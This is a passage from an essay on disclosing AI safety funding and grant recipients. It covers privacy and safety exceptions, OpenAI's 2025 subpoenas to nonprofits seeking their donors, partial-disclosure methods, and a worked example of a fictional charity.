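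Withholding names and amounts to protect privacy is a reasonable default for a student or an independent researcher. The case is weaker for someone who evaluates AI models or advises a government, because other people rely on that person's judgment. If a developer's largest shareholder pays that person's salary, the public's interest in knowing outweighs the person's interest in privacy. A funder can publish the name with a range of amounts to keep the exact salary private.

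Removing a name doesn't always protect privacy. When OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over users' conversations in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, it told the court that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers would leave other private information in the text. The argument obviously served OpenAI's interests, but it was fair. Grant descriptions carry a further risk because the field is small. "£40,000 for a doctoral student in Tallinn to study deception in language models" might identify the student to anyone who works on the subject, so the funder would have to make the place and topic vaguer too.

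Funders also need frank advice about applicants. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information whose disclosure would inhibit "the free and frank provision of advice", and the same reasoning applies to private funders. A reviewer who expects an applicant to read the review may leave out serious doubts, especially if the applicant might judge the reviewer's own proposal next year. The funder would then make worse grants.

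This justifies keeping individual reviews private, and probably the names of rejected applicants. It doesn't justify withholding the names of successful applicants, the selection criteria or the names of panel members. The US National Institutes of Health publishes who sits on its review panels but not who reviewed which application. A funder could do the same and also list the decisions each panel member sat out because of a conflict of interest.

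Grantmakers can sometimes be frank in public, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were in their report. But readers can't tell which doubts the managers left out, and it is easier to be candid about someone who has just received a grant than about someone who hasn't.

### When a name is dangerous

In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its members' names. Members whose identities had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The case concerned compulsory disclosure to a state government, but it shows that revealing a person's name can be enough to put them in danger.

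The Charity Commission's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), the British accounting standard that took effect in January 2026, allows a charity to withhold a grant recipient's name if publishing it could reasonably be expected to cause "serious prejudice" to the charity, the recipient or people connected with it. According to *Charity & Philanthropy Focus*, a guide to the change by the law firm Wedlake Bell, the charity must still disclose the number, total value and general purpose of these grants, and state that it used the exemption.

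In AI safety, the people most likely to need such protection include:

- a researcher in a country whose government punishes people for accepting foreign money
- an employee of a developer who has received a grant for legal advice before reporting wrongdoing
- someone who has already received credible threats because of their work
- an individual evaluator who currently has access to valuable secrets

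A detailed grant entry could be risky for the first two even if it gives no name. A developer, a foundation or an established evaluator could rarely claim a similar risk, because its involvement in the field is already public.

The prospect of criticism alone doesn't justify withholding a donor's name. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (*Washington Examiner*, September 2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Headlines like this are unpleasant for the groups and may exaggerate a donor's influence. But letting critics examine financial ties is one of the main purposes of disclosure, and the groups can reply in public. A donor who faces a realistic threat of violence, dismissal or costly legal action has a better claim to anonymity.

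### OpenAI's subpoenas

The threat of legal action became more concrete in 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was then fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to change its corporate structure. One was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was also working on California's SB 53, a bill the legislature was still considering.

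A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home in August, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later posted the list of document requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed. Mowshowitz is very critical of OpenAI, but the text of the requests speaks for itself. There were nine, and three matter most here:

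- Request 4 covered any actual or potential contribution to Encode from Musk or organisations connected with him.
- Request 5 sought documents showing every one of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution.
- Request 7 sought all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

Request 5 thus covered the existence, identity and amount of every financial tie, whether or not it had anything to do with Musk.

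#### What each side said

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the effort was meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon wrote that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation, in which lawyers start with broad requests and negotiate narrower ones. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, although it had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements.

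Calvin believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Encode objected to the requests and handed over no documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon gave a slightly different account, saying that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when the period for gathering evidence closed.

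The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, received a similar demand. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that OpenAI wanted the group to disclose all of its funding sources, including when and how much each donor gave. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. He objected to the request for the group's communications about OpenAI's restructuring, which he said amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned on Musk's side of the dispute and that this raised questions about its funding. Johnston said the group had no part in the lawsuit.

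Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company to engage with its critics.

The courts did not settle whether the nonprofits should have named their donors. In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta played, ruling that those subjects had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). By May 2026 OpenAI had won the trial against Musk (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*), evidently without Encode's list of donors.

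#### What it means for donors

The episode gives donors to small critics of AI companies reasonable cause for concern. OpenAI, which has vastly more money than Encode, wanted to know who Encode's donors were. There is no public evidence that OpenAI planned to punish any of them, but a donor who also does business with OpenAI might well have hesitated to give again.

Secrecy also hurt Encode, because its incomplete disclosure gave OpenAI an argument for demanding its funders' names. A full public list would have removed that argument, but it would not have protected Encode from the request about SB 53, which had little to do with who funded the group.

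Encode could have answered the question about competitors without naming all its donors. An outside accountant could have checked its records and certified, for example, that no donor of more than $10,000 worked for a rival of OpenAI or owned a substantial stake in one. OpenAI might still have wanted more information, but it would have had a harder time justifying the request. Evaluators with anonymous donors could also use such a certificate, as long as the accountant can find out what the donors own.

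Anonymity offers limited protection from a legal demand, because a group that keeps its donors' names off its website usually still has them in its records. In 2026, two nonprofits outside AI accused a House committee of a "witch hunt" over subpoenas connected with their funding and argued that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment (Dorgan, 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era 'witch hunt'*). Groups can fight such demands in court, but they may lose or run out of money. Information given in one dispute can also be disclosed in another. Bloomberg Law reports that in May 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce testimony from the Musk case for the separate copyright suits against it.

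### Publishing part of the record

Funders and evaluators have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each helps prevent some kinds of harm, but a dishonest organisation could use any of them to hide information.

**Delayed naming** works when the danger has a clear end, such as a product launch or the day an evaluator's access expires. The organisation should fix the date or event in advance. Otherwise it can keep extending the delay, or release the name only after the decision it might have affected, as when a campaign donor is named after the election. The end point can also be very distant. According to OSCR, an older British rule let some charitable trusts withhold recipients' names or the amounts they received while the founder or the founder's spouse was alive. That could mean a delay of half a century.

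**Aggregate figures** give the total value of grants without identifying the recipients. They show how much money went to unnamed recipients, but a total can conceal one very large grant among several small ones. Totals can also protect confidentiality poorly when the group is small, because a total that covers only one grant reveals its exact amount.

A published count of withheld grants lets readers see whether secrecy is rare or routine, but the count is easy to manipulate on its own. A funder could give £2 million to an intermediary that supports 20 unnamed people and count it as one grant. Readers also need the total value of the withheld grants and some indication of whether any recipient is an intermediary.

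Stating a reason for each redaction helps readers judge whether the evaluator removed something important. A useful note would describe the kind of information removed, the harm from publishing it and its effect on the conclusions. For example, a note might read, "We removed two prompts that defeat the safeguards. The conclusion that the safeguards are weak depends partly on them." Readers learn almost nothing if every note just reads "confidential". Even detailed reasons need someone to check them. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Subpoenas Sixteen Thirty Fund Documents Related to Dark Money Operation*, the committee's chairman complains that a political funder supplied "improperly redacted" documents, but readers can't tell whether he is right from the blacked-out pages alone.

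**Full disclosure to an independent body** deals with that problem when public disclosure would be too risky. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. They would let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But a company's board is not independent of the company, so a regulator or an outside reviewer would provide a stronger check. That reviewer should be able to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, even if it can't reveal the missing text. Otherwise, the company could cite the reviewer's involvement while ignoring its objections.

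Such a body can also leak the names it holds. California used to require charities to give the state their largest donors' names in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, after evidence at trial showed that the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms on its website. A body that holds names that are dangerous to release should collect as few as possible and delete them when it no longer needs them.

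### A funder with 40 grants

Suppose a fictional British charity, the Tern Trust, makes 40 grants in 2026, worth £20 million altogether. Three of them are sensitive:

- £60,000 for a researcher in a country that jails people for taking foreign money
- £90,000 for an engineer who plans to leave a developer in September 2027 and do independent research, but hasn't told her employer
- £450,000 for a laboratory to study a specific weakness in the screening of DNA orders

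The laboratory is well known, so naming it does no harm. Only the exact purpose of its grant is dangerous. The other two recipients need anonymity, though for different lengths of time. The Trust could publish this summary, together with a full list of the 37 ordinary grants:

| Type of grant | Number | Total | What the Trust publishes | Reason for leaving something out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grants | 37 | £19,400,000 | Every recipient, amount, date and purpose | Nothing left out |
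| Grant with a general description | 1 | £450,000 | The laboratory's name, the amount, the date and "biosecurity research" | The exact purpose would point to a security weakness |
| Grants with names withheld | 2 | £150,000 | "Support for individual researchers" | Naming them could seriously harm a recipient |
| All grants | 40 | £20,000,000 | | |

A note below the table could add that neither unnamed recipient evaluates AI models for a developer or passes money to anyone else. It could also say that an outside accountant has read both files and that the Trust will review the need for secrecy every year.

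Readers would know that the unnamed grants make up 5% of all grants by number but only 0.75% by value. If they wondered whether the Trust was secretly supporting an evaluator with an income of £3 million, they could work out that the unnamed grants would cover at most 5% of that income, and they would learn from the note that the grants actually covered none of it.

The total value of the withheld grants matters as much as their number. If the Trust had instead withheld the recipient of a single £6 million grant, it could truthfully have claimed to name the recipients of 39 of its 40 grants, or 97.5%, while hiding who received 30% of its money.

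The Trust also has to be careful when it names the engineer. If it publishes her £90,000 grant in September 2027, anyone can subtract it from the £150,000 total and learn that the other grant was £60,000. An official in the researcher's country who can search bank records might then look for a transfer of that size. If the Trust gives the engineer's grant as "between £50,000 and £100,000", the other could be anywhere in the same range. Readers lose very little, because they already know the combined total.

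They still have to trust that the danger to the two recipients is real. The accountant can check the files but might defer to the Trust, which chose and paid for the review. But if the accountant has confirmed the totals, the Trust could be hiding at most £150,000 behind a false claim of danger.
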